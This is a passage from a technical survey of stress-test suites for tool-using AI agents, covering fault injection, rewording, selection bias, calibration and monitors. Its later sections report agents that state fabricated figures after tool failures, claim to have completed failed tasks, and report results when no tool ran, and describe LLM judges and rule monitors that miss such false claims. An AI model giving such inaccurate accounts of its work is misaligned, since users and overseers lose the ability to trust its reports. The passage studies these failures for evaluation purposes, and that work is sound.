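The lowest of 15 stressed cells is partly bad luck, just as the best of several saved versions of an agent is partly good luck. Suppose every cell has a true success rate of 70% and a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured score will average about 63%. A report that picks out this cell and calls it the agent's weak point will exaggerate the weakness and may have picked the wrong cell. (The bias is smaller when all the cells use the same tasks, since their errors then tend to move together.)

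The remedy is to choose the worst cell on one half of the tasks and measure it again on the other half. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal version of this method for a related problem. A developer compares several agent designs, picks the one with the best average, and then searches for kinds of task on which its advantage disappears. Both choices depend on the same results, so both can be due to luck.

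Their procedure splits the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all runs of a task in the same set. On the discovery set, it searches for a rule that shrinks the winner's advantage by giving more weight to certain tasks. The rule can use only facts known before a run, such as the length of the request or the tools it needs. The procedure then fixes the rule, applies it to the confirmation set, and calculates error margins that cover all the planned comparisons together. If small changes to the discovery data produce a different rule, the procedure yields no conclusion.

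The researchers tested the procedure on 80 τ-bench tasks, split evenly between a discovery set and a confirmation set, with two runs per task and three agent designs. With the model Qwen3-8B, a design that plans ahead and checks its work beat plain ReAct by 3.75 points on the discovery set, a difference of three runs in 80, but had no advantage on the confirmation set. With Qwen2.5-7B, a design that asks for approval before irreversible actions won instead, but its 2.5-point lead on the confirmation set was too small to confirm. The procedure confirmed none of the 20 planned claims.

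These results don't show that the designs are equally good. Forty confirmation tasks are enough to detect only large differences, and both models failed many tasks with every design. Even in a simulation with 200 confirmation tasks, the procedure found and confirmed a weakness the researchers had planted only 64.6% of the time. Xu, Sun and colleagues conclude that the next study needs new tasks, not just more runs of the same ones.

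The same split works for choosing among stressors, although their stress is a change in the mix of tasks. Splitting halves the number of tasks behind each result. A tester who wants to keep all 100 tasks can list the 15 comparisons in advance, report every one, and use margins of error about 1.5 times as wide. Multiple comparisons also cause false alarms for developers who follow AWS's advice to block a release when any failure test gets worse. With 15 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an agent that hasn't changed would be blocked 54% of the time.

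### Which suite covers which stressor

No published suite seems to combine all four stressors. The table shows which stressors each of the main suites includes. "Faults" covers failed tools and, for robots, failed sensors or controls.

| Suite | Rewording | Faults | Changed dynamics or interface | Delayed reward | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench (Gupta) | Yes | Yes | Changed formats, as one of the faults | No | Rewording with faults |
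| AgentPerturb (Xu, Han and colleagues) | Requests with missing, extra or wrong details | No | Wrong or missing tool descriptions | No | No |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no new versions of a tool's interface | No | No |
| AgentRobustBench (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Reworded tool descriptions | No | One small test |
| ToolMaze (Zhu and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
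| *ScrambleToolBench* | No | Timeouts | Tool names that move | No | All of its stressors together |
| *StressWeb* | No | Yes | Changed responses to actions | No | No |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Pairs and triples |
| RobustRLlib (Chen and colleagues) | No | Noise and late signals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | No | Stuck and dropped sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

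A suite can change the reward without delaying it. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) disturbs the reward the agent observes, and Wibowo and colleagues change the size of the rewards in their grid world, but neither tests delayed reward.

The suite from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues comes closest to covering all four stressors. It lacks only reworded prompts, because its simulated robots take no instructions. The suites for language-model agents all lack delayed reward, probably because they test finished models, many of which outsiders can't retrain. A developer with its own training system could add delayed reward to any of these suites.

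## Two suites that disagree about what breaks agents

Two stress suites from 2026 support opposite conclusions about whether developers should first make agents robust to reworded requests or to tool failures. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, found that most agents coped well when tools failed, but some did considerably worse when users reworded their requests. In AgentRobustBench, built by Zhou and colleagues, changes of wording reduced performance by less than 5 points on average, while an error on the first tool call reduced it by about 30 and misleading tool descriptions by about 40.

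### The two designs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each short answer must match the key apart from formatting. The second is the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the audit of its answer key.

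GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In other runs, the researchers injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 20%. In others again, they changed formats, for example by giving a departure time as "2:00 PM" where the tool used to return "14:00:00". (They also asked the agents how confident they were.)

AgentRobustBench uses 199 short requests from five older benchmarks, and each request has a known correct tool call. The model chooses from about three to eight tools on average, depending on the source benchmark. Zhou and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and one closed model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They applied 22 stressors one at a time, which produced 3,522 stressed cases, and a program compared the model's call with the answer key. (The conference version, *When Simulation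 Lies*, calls the suite RobustBench-TC.)

The table shows average retention, the share of their clean score that agents kept under stress. The Princeton column averages the scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard for the study.

| | Princeton, 15 agents | AgentRobustBench, 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Failing tools | 0.97 | 0.56 |

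In percentage points, the Princeton agents lost roughly 2 points to faults and 7 or 8 to rewording.

The Princeton agents varied about as much under faults as under rewording. Retention ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 under faults and from 0.76 to 0.96 under rewording. But the typical agent lost less under faults. Eight of the 15 showed no loss under faults, while all 15 lost something under rewording.

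### Typos and rewording

The studies' findings on wording are closer than their summaries suggest. The drop of under 5 points in AgentRobustBench is an average over four kinds of change. Across the 21 models, typos lowered scores by 7.7 points, reworded requests by 2.1, and reworded tool and parameter descriptions by less than 1 point each. With typos, 17 of the models lost more than 5 points, and one of them lost 13.

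The typo test is the fairest comparison because the Princeton rewordings contained typos. Agents lost 7.7 points on it, about as much as the Princeton agents did. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from averaging typos with changes to text that users never write.

The type of task also matters, as results within the Princeton study show. The same models faced the same style of rewording on both benchmarks. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. One agent in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* lost 30% of its accuracy. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy to rewording but lost 8% of it when formats changed, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The older GPT-5.2 lost 13% to rewording, equivalent to two of the 26 tasks, according to Princeton University's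 *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom that GAIA allows, the effect described earlier for open-ended tasks. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in that the simulated airline customer can answer questions and correct a misunderstanding, whereas a GAIA question arrives as a single message.

Some of the GAIA loss may also come from the rewordings themselves. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes formatting debris and versions shorter than ten characters. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, which makes the task easier by letting the agent skip two steps. It also asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent, which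 could change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues checked their wording more carefully. They had GPT-5.4 compare 196 pairs of original and altered text, and it found no change of intent in any of them. It also flagged a hospital request in which typos had turned the names into "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", although the instructions ruled out changes to names. A model that copies those spellings into its call fails, so damaged names may account for part of the 7.7 points.

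### How often the agents met an error

A fault rate of 20% sounds severe, but the Princeton agents probably saw errors in only about 2% of their calls. In the researchers' pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times before it shows the agent an error, and the three attempts have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. The chance that a call ends in a visible error is therefore

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

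(The accompanying text says the agent retries, but in the code the harness does.) About 19% of ten-call runs would then contain an error visible to the agent. If the harness had passed on every fault, the figure would be 89%. In AgentRobustBench it is 100%, because the first call always fails.

This difference could account for most of the gap. Suppose runs with a visible error did 29 points worse, as runs with a failed first call did in AgentRobustBench. The Princeton agents would then lose 0.19 × 29, or about 5.5 points, in ten-call runs. They actually lost about 2. Ten calls per run is an assumption, but even at twenty the predicted loss would be only 10 points.

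The suites also differ in what an agent can do after an error. AgentRobustBench gives the model one more turn and scores only that turn. In one case, a user asked for an account balance and supplied a token. The call timed out, and the model scored zero for asking for the token again. In τ-bench, the simulated customer would have repeated the token and the run would have continued, so the same response would have caused a short delay.

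Persistent errors make recovery much harder. Zhou and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model that answered 47.7% of requests correctly after one timeout. When they let the timeout recur on its retries, up to three times, its score fell to 14.6%. It would have scored about 27% if it had kept retrying at the same rate as after the first error, so it also became less likely to retry as the errors continued. In the Princeton suite, an agent that repeated a failed call had only a 2% chance of getting another visible error.

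### Errors that a retry should not fix

AgentRobustBench gives credit only if the agent makes the correct call again, whatever the error was. The next table lists the drop for each error in percentage points.

| Error on the first call | Average of 21 models | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed response | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Timeout | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Server error | 23.3 | 9.5 |
| Response in the wrong format | 30.5 | 18.6 |
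| Rate limit | 43.4 | 63.8 |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 49.0 | 61.3 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between errors as small compared with those between models, but the average drop ranges from 14 to 49 points depending on the error. The largest drops come from the two errors for which an immediate retry makes least sense. One is rejected credentials, where repeating the call won't help and a good agent tells the user. The other is a rate limit, where the agent should wait, but this test gives it no way to do so.

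The other four errors cause an average drop of 21 points, which is still large, so the scoring explains only part of the result. The mix of errors explains even less. The seven fault types listed for the Princeton tests include no credential errors, and more than half of the injected faults were timeouts and server errors. Weighting the AgentRobustBench results for the four errors that both suites share by how often each occurs in the Princeton tests gives a drop of about 25 points.

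Model strength is the most obvious explanation for the gap and the hardest to check, because no model appears in both studies. The table offers some support, since o4-mini lost less than half as much as the average model on malformed responses and server errors, and a little more than half as much on timeouts. But weak agents also passed the Princeton test. The three least accurate agents on the tracker, with clean scores between 17% and 28%, kept all of their accuracy under faults, which suggests that the test is mild. Running o4-mini through the Princeton suite, or GPT-5.5 through AgentRobustBench, would separate the effect of the models from that of the tests.

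### Tools with misleading labels

The Princeton study has no test comparable to the one in which misleading descriptions caused a 40-point drop, so the two suites can't disagree about that result. Zhou and colleagues add a second tool that resembles the right one, then change the names and descriptions so that they suggest different choices. For the flight agent, the description of a tool called search_budget might list a higher price than that of the ordinary search tool. They often add a phrase such as "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request, and models tend to pick the tool with the cheap-sounding name without considering its description.

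This is a useful test of whether an agent reads descriptions, but a stressor must leave the task the same, and some of these cases make it harder. The user has added a condition, and the agent has to compare costs that did not exist before.

The answer key also appears doubtful for two of the six variants, which shorten a tool's name and produced by far the largest drops, 54 and 57 points on average. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The tools include country_info.capital, which was the right answer in the clean test, and a new one called cou_info.cap, which is the only right answer in the stressed version. The model picked the first and scored zero, even though the user would lose nothing if both tools return Brasília.

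Without the two variants, the average drop is 31 points. For o4-mini, the drop shrinks from 33 points to 13, which makes misleading labels look much less dangerous for a stronger model.

The drop also compares scores on different sets of tasks. The clean score uses all 199 requests, while the misleading-label tests leave out one of the five source benchmarks and cover an average of 116 requests each. If those requests are harder or easier than the rest, the difference becomes part of the drop. The tests with similar or duplicate tools have the same flaw. Some of the largest models seemed to do better when another tool had the same name as the right one, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tool helped them choose. An easier set of requests would produce the same result. The rewording and failed-call tests use all 199 requests, so their drops don't have this problem.

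### Larger models

Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families. The Qwen3 models are general models, and other research groups trained the MUA-RL and LoopTool models from them by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the clean score followed by the average score after a failed first call, in percent.

| Family | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
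| Qwen3 | 67.3 → 38.0 | 74.9 → 49.8 | 75.4 → 37.7 |
| MUA-RL | 67.8 → 44.9 | 62.8 → 42.6 | 68.3 → 46.6 |
| LoopTool | 71.4 → 41.8 | – | 77.9 → 38.3 |

A model with a higher clean score can drop further, so a larger drop alone would prove little. But the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and LoopTool also scored slightly lower after an error than the 8-billion versions did, and MUA-RL's 32-billion version scored less than 2 points higher than its 8-billion version. The researchers say MUA-RL is the only family in which the largest model had the smallest drops, but its 14-billion version dropped less than the 32-billion version on both failed calls and misleading labels.

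Timeouts account for much of the larger models' low scores. Qwen3 lost half a point to them at 8 billion parameters and 28 points at 32 billion, and LoopTool's loss rose from 1.5 points to 24. Perhaps the larger models more often tell the user that the tool failed, which would score zero here even though many users would want to know. The published breakdown of failures doesn't cover these models, so this is a guess.

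The Princeton team reports that robustness generally improves with model size. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of most of these models, so the team compares cheap, leading and reasoning models, which also differ in training. AgentRobustBench shows that size alone doesn't guarantee better recovery, but it covers only models of up to 32 billion parameters and one closed model of unknown size.

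In late November 2026 the Princeton tracker still covered 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The final results are more trustworthy than the preprint's because the researchers fixed three leaks that let agents find the GAIA answers. One was a file containing the correct answer in a folder the agent could open. An agent that finds the answer will do well however the question is worded, so such leaks can hide sensitivity to rewording.

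### Training on varied conditions

Domain randomization, mentioned earlier as a way to prepare robots for changed dynamics, varies the simulator during training. The developer draws new values of friction, lighting or camera noise for each training run from a range D and looks for the policy with the best average return J:

max over π of [ average of J(π; δ), with δ drawn from D ]

Researchers hope the real world will fall within the range. Some versions widen the range as the policy improves, and others adjust it using runs on the real robot. Because the method maximizes an average, a condition that is rare in D has little influence on the policy.

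Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool use and called the result ToolRL-DR. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and followed the public ToolRL recipe, which trains with GRPO and gives up to 1 point for a call's format and 3 for its correctness. They changed only the training examples. They trained one model entirely on altered examples and another on a mixture that was about half clean. The alterations came from 16 of the 22 stressors: changes of wording, similar or duplicate tools, and misleading labels. Zhou and colleagues left out failed calls because a fixed set of examples can't contain an error that appears only after the model acts.

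The table compares these two models with the public ToolRL model, a model trained by imitation on ordinary examples, and the original model. Scores are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Changed wording | Similar tools | Misleading labels | Failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Imitation, ordinary examples | 59.8 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement, ordinary examples | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
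| Reinforcement, half altered | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| Reinforcement, all altered | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

When all the training examples were altered, a failed first call lowered the score by 23.1 points instead of 31.5, even though training included no failed calls. The clean score did not fall. The researchers trained only once on each mixture, but both runs produced nearly the same gain on failed calls, which makes a lucky run less likely.

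As the first row shows, the model scored 37.1% after a failed call before any of this training, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that to 32.3%. So about half of the 9-point improvement only recovered this loss. Scores after failed calls also fell, but by less, in the two other models that Zhou and colleagues tested before and after ToolRL training. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower these scores. MUA-RL, which trains over several turns with a simulated user, did better after failed calls than the Qwen3 model of the same size at 8 and 32 billion parameters, but worse at 14 billion.

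Training the model to imitate clean examples harmed it far more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Afterward, the model recovered from only 2% of failed tool calls.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a dose response, in which more altered examples bring smaller drops. This holds for misleading labels, but for changed wording the half-altered model had the largest drop of the three models trained by reinforcement learning. For failed calls, the two mixtures had equal drops, so half the altered examples seem to have been enough.

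### What the extra retries cost

The suite contains 1,194 runs in which the first call fails, one for each combination of six errors and 199 requests. This is how those runs ended for the ToolRL model and for the model trained only on altered examples.

| Outcome | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | about 462 |
| Text with no further call | 380 | about 240 |

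Failures fell from 808 to 702 because about 140 fewer runs ended in text instead of a tool call, while wrong calls rose by about 34. Correct calls rose by 106, so the model gained roughly three for each additional wrong one. The researchers see this as a more persistent habit of retrying, but the model could instead have become more willing to call a tool in any unusual situation. Every request in the suite has a correct call, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

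Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a wrong call does. Let a correct call be worth 1, a run that ends in text 0, and a wrong call −c. The change in value is then

106 − 34c

which is positive as long as c is less than about 3. A wrong search by the flight agent costs almost nothing, so more retries are welcome. A wrong call to confirm buys Ana Ruiz a ticket she didn't ask for, and few travel offices would accept one of those for every three extra bookings.

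The figure of 106 extra successes is also generous, because about 22 of them came after the service had rejected the agent's credentials and another 24 after a rate limit. In a real service, most of those retries would fail again. If only the other 60 count, and the number of extra wrong calls stays the same, the trade is worthwhile while c is below 1.8.

A developer could keep most of the benefit by following the earlier rule of retrying freely only when a call is safe to repeat. As a next step, Zhou and colleagues instead propose training with error responses, as Chen and colleagues did in Bench2Robust, and with a reward that takes retrying into account.

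### Held-out stressors

Once a developer trains an agent on a stressor, that stressor no longer tests how the agent handles unfamiliar conditions. The expected return that training maximizes now includes the stressor, so the agent's score under it is an in-distribution score. That score is still useful for checking whether the training worked.

A held-out stressor is one that the developer uses only for testing. Zhou and colleagues showed how much this matters in a small experiment. They trained two models on equal numbers of altered examples. The first model's examples included changes of wording and similar tools, and the second's also included misleading labels. They then tested both models on misleading labels.

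| Training examples | Score with misleading labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8% |
| Changed wording and similar tools | 23.0% |
| The same, plus misleading labels | 30.3% |

Training on the other stressors raised the score by 4.2 points, and adding misleading labels to the training raised it by another 7.3. The held-out result suggests that gains on new stressors would be closer to 4 points. A developer who tested only the second model would see a gain of 11.5 points and might expect similar gains on new stressors.

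How far a stressor is from the training set also matters. Suppose a developer trains the flight agent with timeouts on the search tool. A timeout on the hold tool is then a new example of a familiar stressor, a server error is a new stressor of a related kind, and a changed date format is a different kind of stressor. The agent may handle the hold tool's timeout because it has learned to repeat a call after a timeout, yet have learned nothing that helps with the date format. AgentRobustBench and the ToolRL-DR training set share no examples, but they share 16 kinds of change, so except for its results on failed calls, the new model's scores are for stressors close to those in its training set.

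A held-out stressor becomes a less reliable test as the developer reuses it to choose between training recipes. If the developer tries ten recipes and keeps the one that does best on timeouts, timeouts have influenced the agent even though no training example contained one. One remedy is to rotate which stressors are held out. With four groups of stressors, the developer trains four agents, each without one group, and tests each agent on the group it missed. The average of the four results estimates how well the recipe prepares an agent for a new kind of stressor. The final agent can then train on all four groups. Each training run took Zhou and colleagues about nine hours on two workstation graphics cards, so the procedure is practical for a model of this size.

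Outsiders can't do this with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 because they don't know which failures the developers trained on. The agents in the Princeton study may have near-perfect fault scores because they handle unfamiliar errors well, or because their training included thousands of timeouts.

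## What a large drop without a warning implies

A failed booking does less harm if the user finds out in time to book another way. A warning is any signal that a run may have failed, and it must reach the user early enough for them to act. A failed run without a warning is a silent failure.

Warnings have three sources:

- The agent can report low confidence, ask a question or tell the user that a tool failed.
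- The environment can return an error message, such as "payment declined".
- A monitor outside the agent, either another language model or an ordinary program, can check the run and raise an alarm.

A robot policy that outputs only motor commands cannot ask a question, so its warnings have to come from the other two sources.

An error message usually reaches the agent first, and the user sees it only if the agent or the harness passes it on. Agents can also ignore such messages, as the ALFWorld agents did when they kept making malformed calls after "Invalid tool format". Timing also matters, because the user can step in if the agent doubts its choice of flight before it calls confirm, but not after it has bought a non-refundable ticket.

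### Two hundred bookings

Suppose an agent attempts 200 bookings clean and the same 200 under a stressor. The numbers are invented.

| | Clean | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 20 | 80 |
| Failed runs with a warning | 15 | 20 |
| Silent failures | 5 | 60 |
| Successful runs | 180 | 120 |
| Successful runs with a warning (false alarms) | 9 | 6 |
| All warnings | 24 | 26 |

The success rate falls from 90% in the clean runs to 60% in the stressed ones, so failures quadruple. Silent failures rise twelvefold because the agent also warns of only 25% of its failures, down from 75%. At the old warning rate, there would have been 20 silent failures in the stressed runs. The other 40 are silent because the agent warns less often.

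The user gets 24 warnings in one condition and 26 in the other, so they can't tell from the number of warnings that anything has changed. But the failure rate among runs without a warning rises from 5 in 176 (3%) to 60 in 174 (34%). In the second condition, a user who trusts every booking that comes without a warning would be wrong about a third of them.

An agent would have no silent failures if it attached a warning to every run, but then the user would have to check every booking. A suite should therefore report both the share of failures that come with a warning and the share of successes that do. In this example the second figure, the false-alarm rate, is 5% in both conditions.

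### Calibration and discrimination

Testers often ask an agent for its confidence as a percentage. The answers are calibrated if they match the success rate. If the agent states 80% confidence in each of ten bookings and eight are right, it is well calibrated. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 points. The usual summary groups runs by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

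calibration error = sum over groups of (runs in group / all runs) × |average confidence − success rate|

Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Suppose the agent gave 90% and 60% to two successful bookings, and 70% and 30% to two failed ones. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so discrimination is 0.75. Statisticians call this measure AUROC. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

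An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it states 90% confidence for every booking and its clean score is 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 20 failures. Under the stressor, that stated confidence is 30 points too high. An agent with good discrimination and poor calibration is more useful, because a person can check the bookings it is least confident about.

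Rabanser and colleagues measured both calibration and discrimination by showing each agent the record of its run afterward and asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. So on GAIA, newer agents estimated their overall success rate more accurately but didn't get better at spotting their own wrong answers. The researchers describe this result as "no per-task warning signal". They suggest that on the airline tasks, the simulated customer's replies help agents tell whether they have succeeded.

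The study reports one calibration score and one discrimination score for each agent on each benchmark, but doesn't break them down by stressor. An agent could score well on both and still be as confident when a tool returns wrong data as when the tool works. The confidence question also comes after the run, too late to prevent a purchase. A suite for the flight agent could include the question just before the confirm call in every cell.

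### Wrong answers after a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, separated silent failures from other outcomes. They gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system with databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. Every task had another route to the answer. The researchers sorted 2,100 runs into three groups: correct answers, wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact, and runs in which the agent reported a failure or gave no result. The second group is counted as silent failures in the last column of the table.

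| Agent | Correct | Wrong, stated as fact | No result | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, but half of Haiku's failures were silent, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's. In another test, the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in text before each action. The success rate stayed within 0.1 points of its original value, but wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so a suite that counted only successes would have missed the change.

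Incomplete data did the most harm. Agents stated wrong answers in 38.3% of runs with that fault, even though the fault sometimes left the data unchanged. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents stated wrong answers in 15.3% of runs and gave no result in 78.1%. The researchers checked whether the content of the reply was responsible by keeping the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

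Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in wrong answers and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from neither.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task. The agent had to look up one value, such as an account balance, and the tool always returned something unusable. With a typical prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash either stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for declining in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. ToolMaze's unannounced failures were likewise the hardest for agents to handle. However, the 45.3% may exaggerate how many users would be misled, because the count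 includes answers that repeat the unusable text, and a user who reads "The current balance is #Zx!!" knows that something went wrong.

The two studies had different results for announced errors. Agents in the first sometimes gave wrong answers after a refusal, while Gemini in the second never did after an error. This is probably because the tasks differed. An agent that has another way to find the answer keeps working after a refusal and can make a mistake later, whereas an agent with no alternative to a failed lookup can do little except report the failure.

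Some agents report results even though no tool ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on which of 13 models was tested. The harness was largely the cause. When a message contained both a tool call and a final answer, the harness took the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model got no tool result.

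Silent failures are common even without a stressor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer service runs by eight models on τ²-bench. The agent claimed to have completed the task in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated telecom customers can check the result themselves. Testers therefore have to count silent failures in the clean runs too, or they will blame the stressor for failures that also happen without it.

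### Monitors that miss the same failures

A second model that reads the record of each run may also miss failures that the agent reports as successes. Advani tested five language models as judges on τ²-bench, with several prompts. None scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as successful if it ended with a confident message. A simple statistical classifier based on the words in the transcript scored 0.83 on held-out tasks, but it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it might miss new kinds of failure.

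A monitor can also compare the agent's answer with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built one that checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in any tool result, recalculates totals, and returns failed answers to the agent for revision. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also gives advice after errors. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points while wrong ones fell by 6.9.

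The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It acted only after an error, and incomplete data produce none, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, because a total based on half the rows agrees with those rows. A check can even add false assurance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. Some accepted the approval of a verification tool that compared only the times, and reported full confidence.

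A monitor that stops runs always reduces the number of wrong answers, so it should be compared with stopping the same number of runs at random. Gurram's monitor, a small set of rules, stopped GPT-4o mini on 33.5% of tasks and cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random stops would have cut them to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from stopping the right runs. Those figures come from a crude text-matching grader. With a stricter grader, the monitor did no better than chance. Without the monitor, the agent failed 100 of the 186 tasks on which the monitor had stopped it, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 failures.

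A fixed alert threshold can also miss a large change. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) set an alert to fire if new instructions raised an agent's average number of tool calls per run by five. The average rose by 4.86, so the alert did not fire, even though the agent was making more than four times as many calls as before.

### Checking every step of a run

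Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, propose a rule for deciding which runs to accept. Each step receives a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the scores combine into one for the run:

run risk = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

If the flight agent's search, hold and confirm steps score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the run's risk is 0.35. The developer grades a set of past runs and chooses the highest cutoff that keeps accepted failures below a limit, usually 8% of all runs in the experiments. If a run's risk is above the cutoff, the system stops it, tries again or asks a person.

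In their first simulation, searches became less reliable and tools noisier partway through.

| What the rule scores | Accepted failures after the change | Runs stopped, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 10.4% | 56.8% |
| Whole run | 1.3% | 64.3% |
| Whole run, adjusted for changed conditions | 0.6% | 67.7% |

Scoring the whole run accounted for most of the difference. But all three rules stopped more than half the runs, and accepted failures are measured as a share of all runs, so a rule that stopped every run would have an accepted-failure rate of zero. The method also depends on step scores rising when a step goes wrong, and a sales table with half its data missing could still get a low score if it looks complete.

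The rule's exact guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same range of conditions as the graded ones. To deal with changed conditions, the method gives more weight w to graded runs that resemble the current one, and calculates how many runs effectively support the decision:

effective number of runs = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If only five of 100 graded runs resemble the current one, and they share all the weight equally, the effective number of graded runs is five. A low number is a warning that conditions are unfamiliar, and it can appear before anything has failed. In one test, the median margin of error after the change was 0.675, and the limit was 0.08. The guarantee was then almost useless, although only 0.3% of runs were accepted and failed. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a reason to stop more runs or grade new ones.

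Developers can miss warnings during training for a similar reason. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes long training runs in which the usual averages, including reward and loss, stayed steady while the model became unstable after tool calls. The engineers compared the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) with the probability a reference model gave it. The largest differences grew steadily in text the model wrote after a tool call, but not elsewhere.

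An average can easily hide this. Suppose 90 of every 100 tokens come before any tool call. If the average difference falls from 0.10 to 0.08 for those tokens and rises from 0.10 to 0.28 for the other ten, the overall average stays at 0.10. Microsoft reproduced the pattern only in a small experiment and gives few numbers. Its account is about training, so it is evidence about what developers can overlook, not about how often finished agents fail without warning.

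### How training can remove warnings

Most benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that stops with a warning and one that fails silently. This is fine for measuring the success rate, but not for training an agent with that score as the reward. Suppose the flight agent suspects that its list of fares is incomplete. If it books anyway, it has a 20% chance of being right and earns 0.2 on average. If it stops and tells the user, it earns nothing. Training therefore favours booking even when the booking is probably wrong.

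The reward can separate the two outcomes. If a correct booking earns 1, a warned stop earns 0 and a silent failure costs c, then booking with probability p of success is worth

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should book when it has a better-than-even chance. But if c is too high, the agent will stop on tasks it could have completed, so the training tasks must include many on which stopping is a mistake.

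There is some evidence that training can shift agents away from stopping, as it did for the AgentRobustBench model trained on altered examples.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for accurate warnings directly. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters stated, with every action, its confidence that the run would succeed. The main reward for this was

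1 − (confidence − outcome)²

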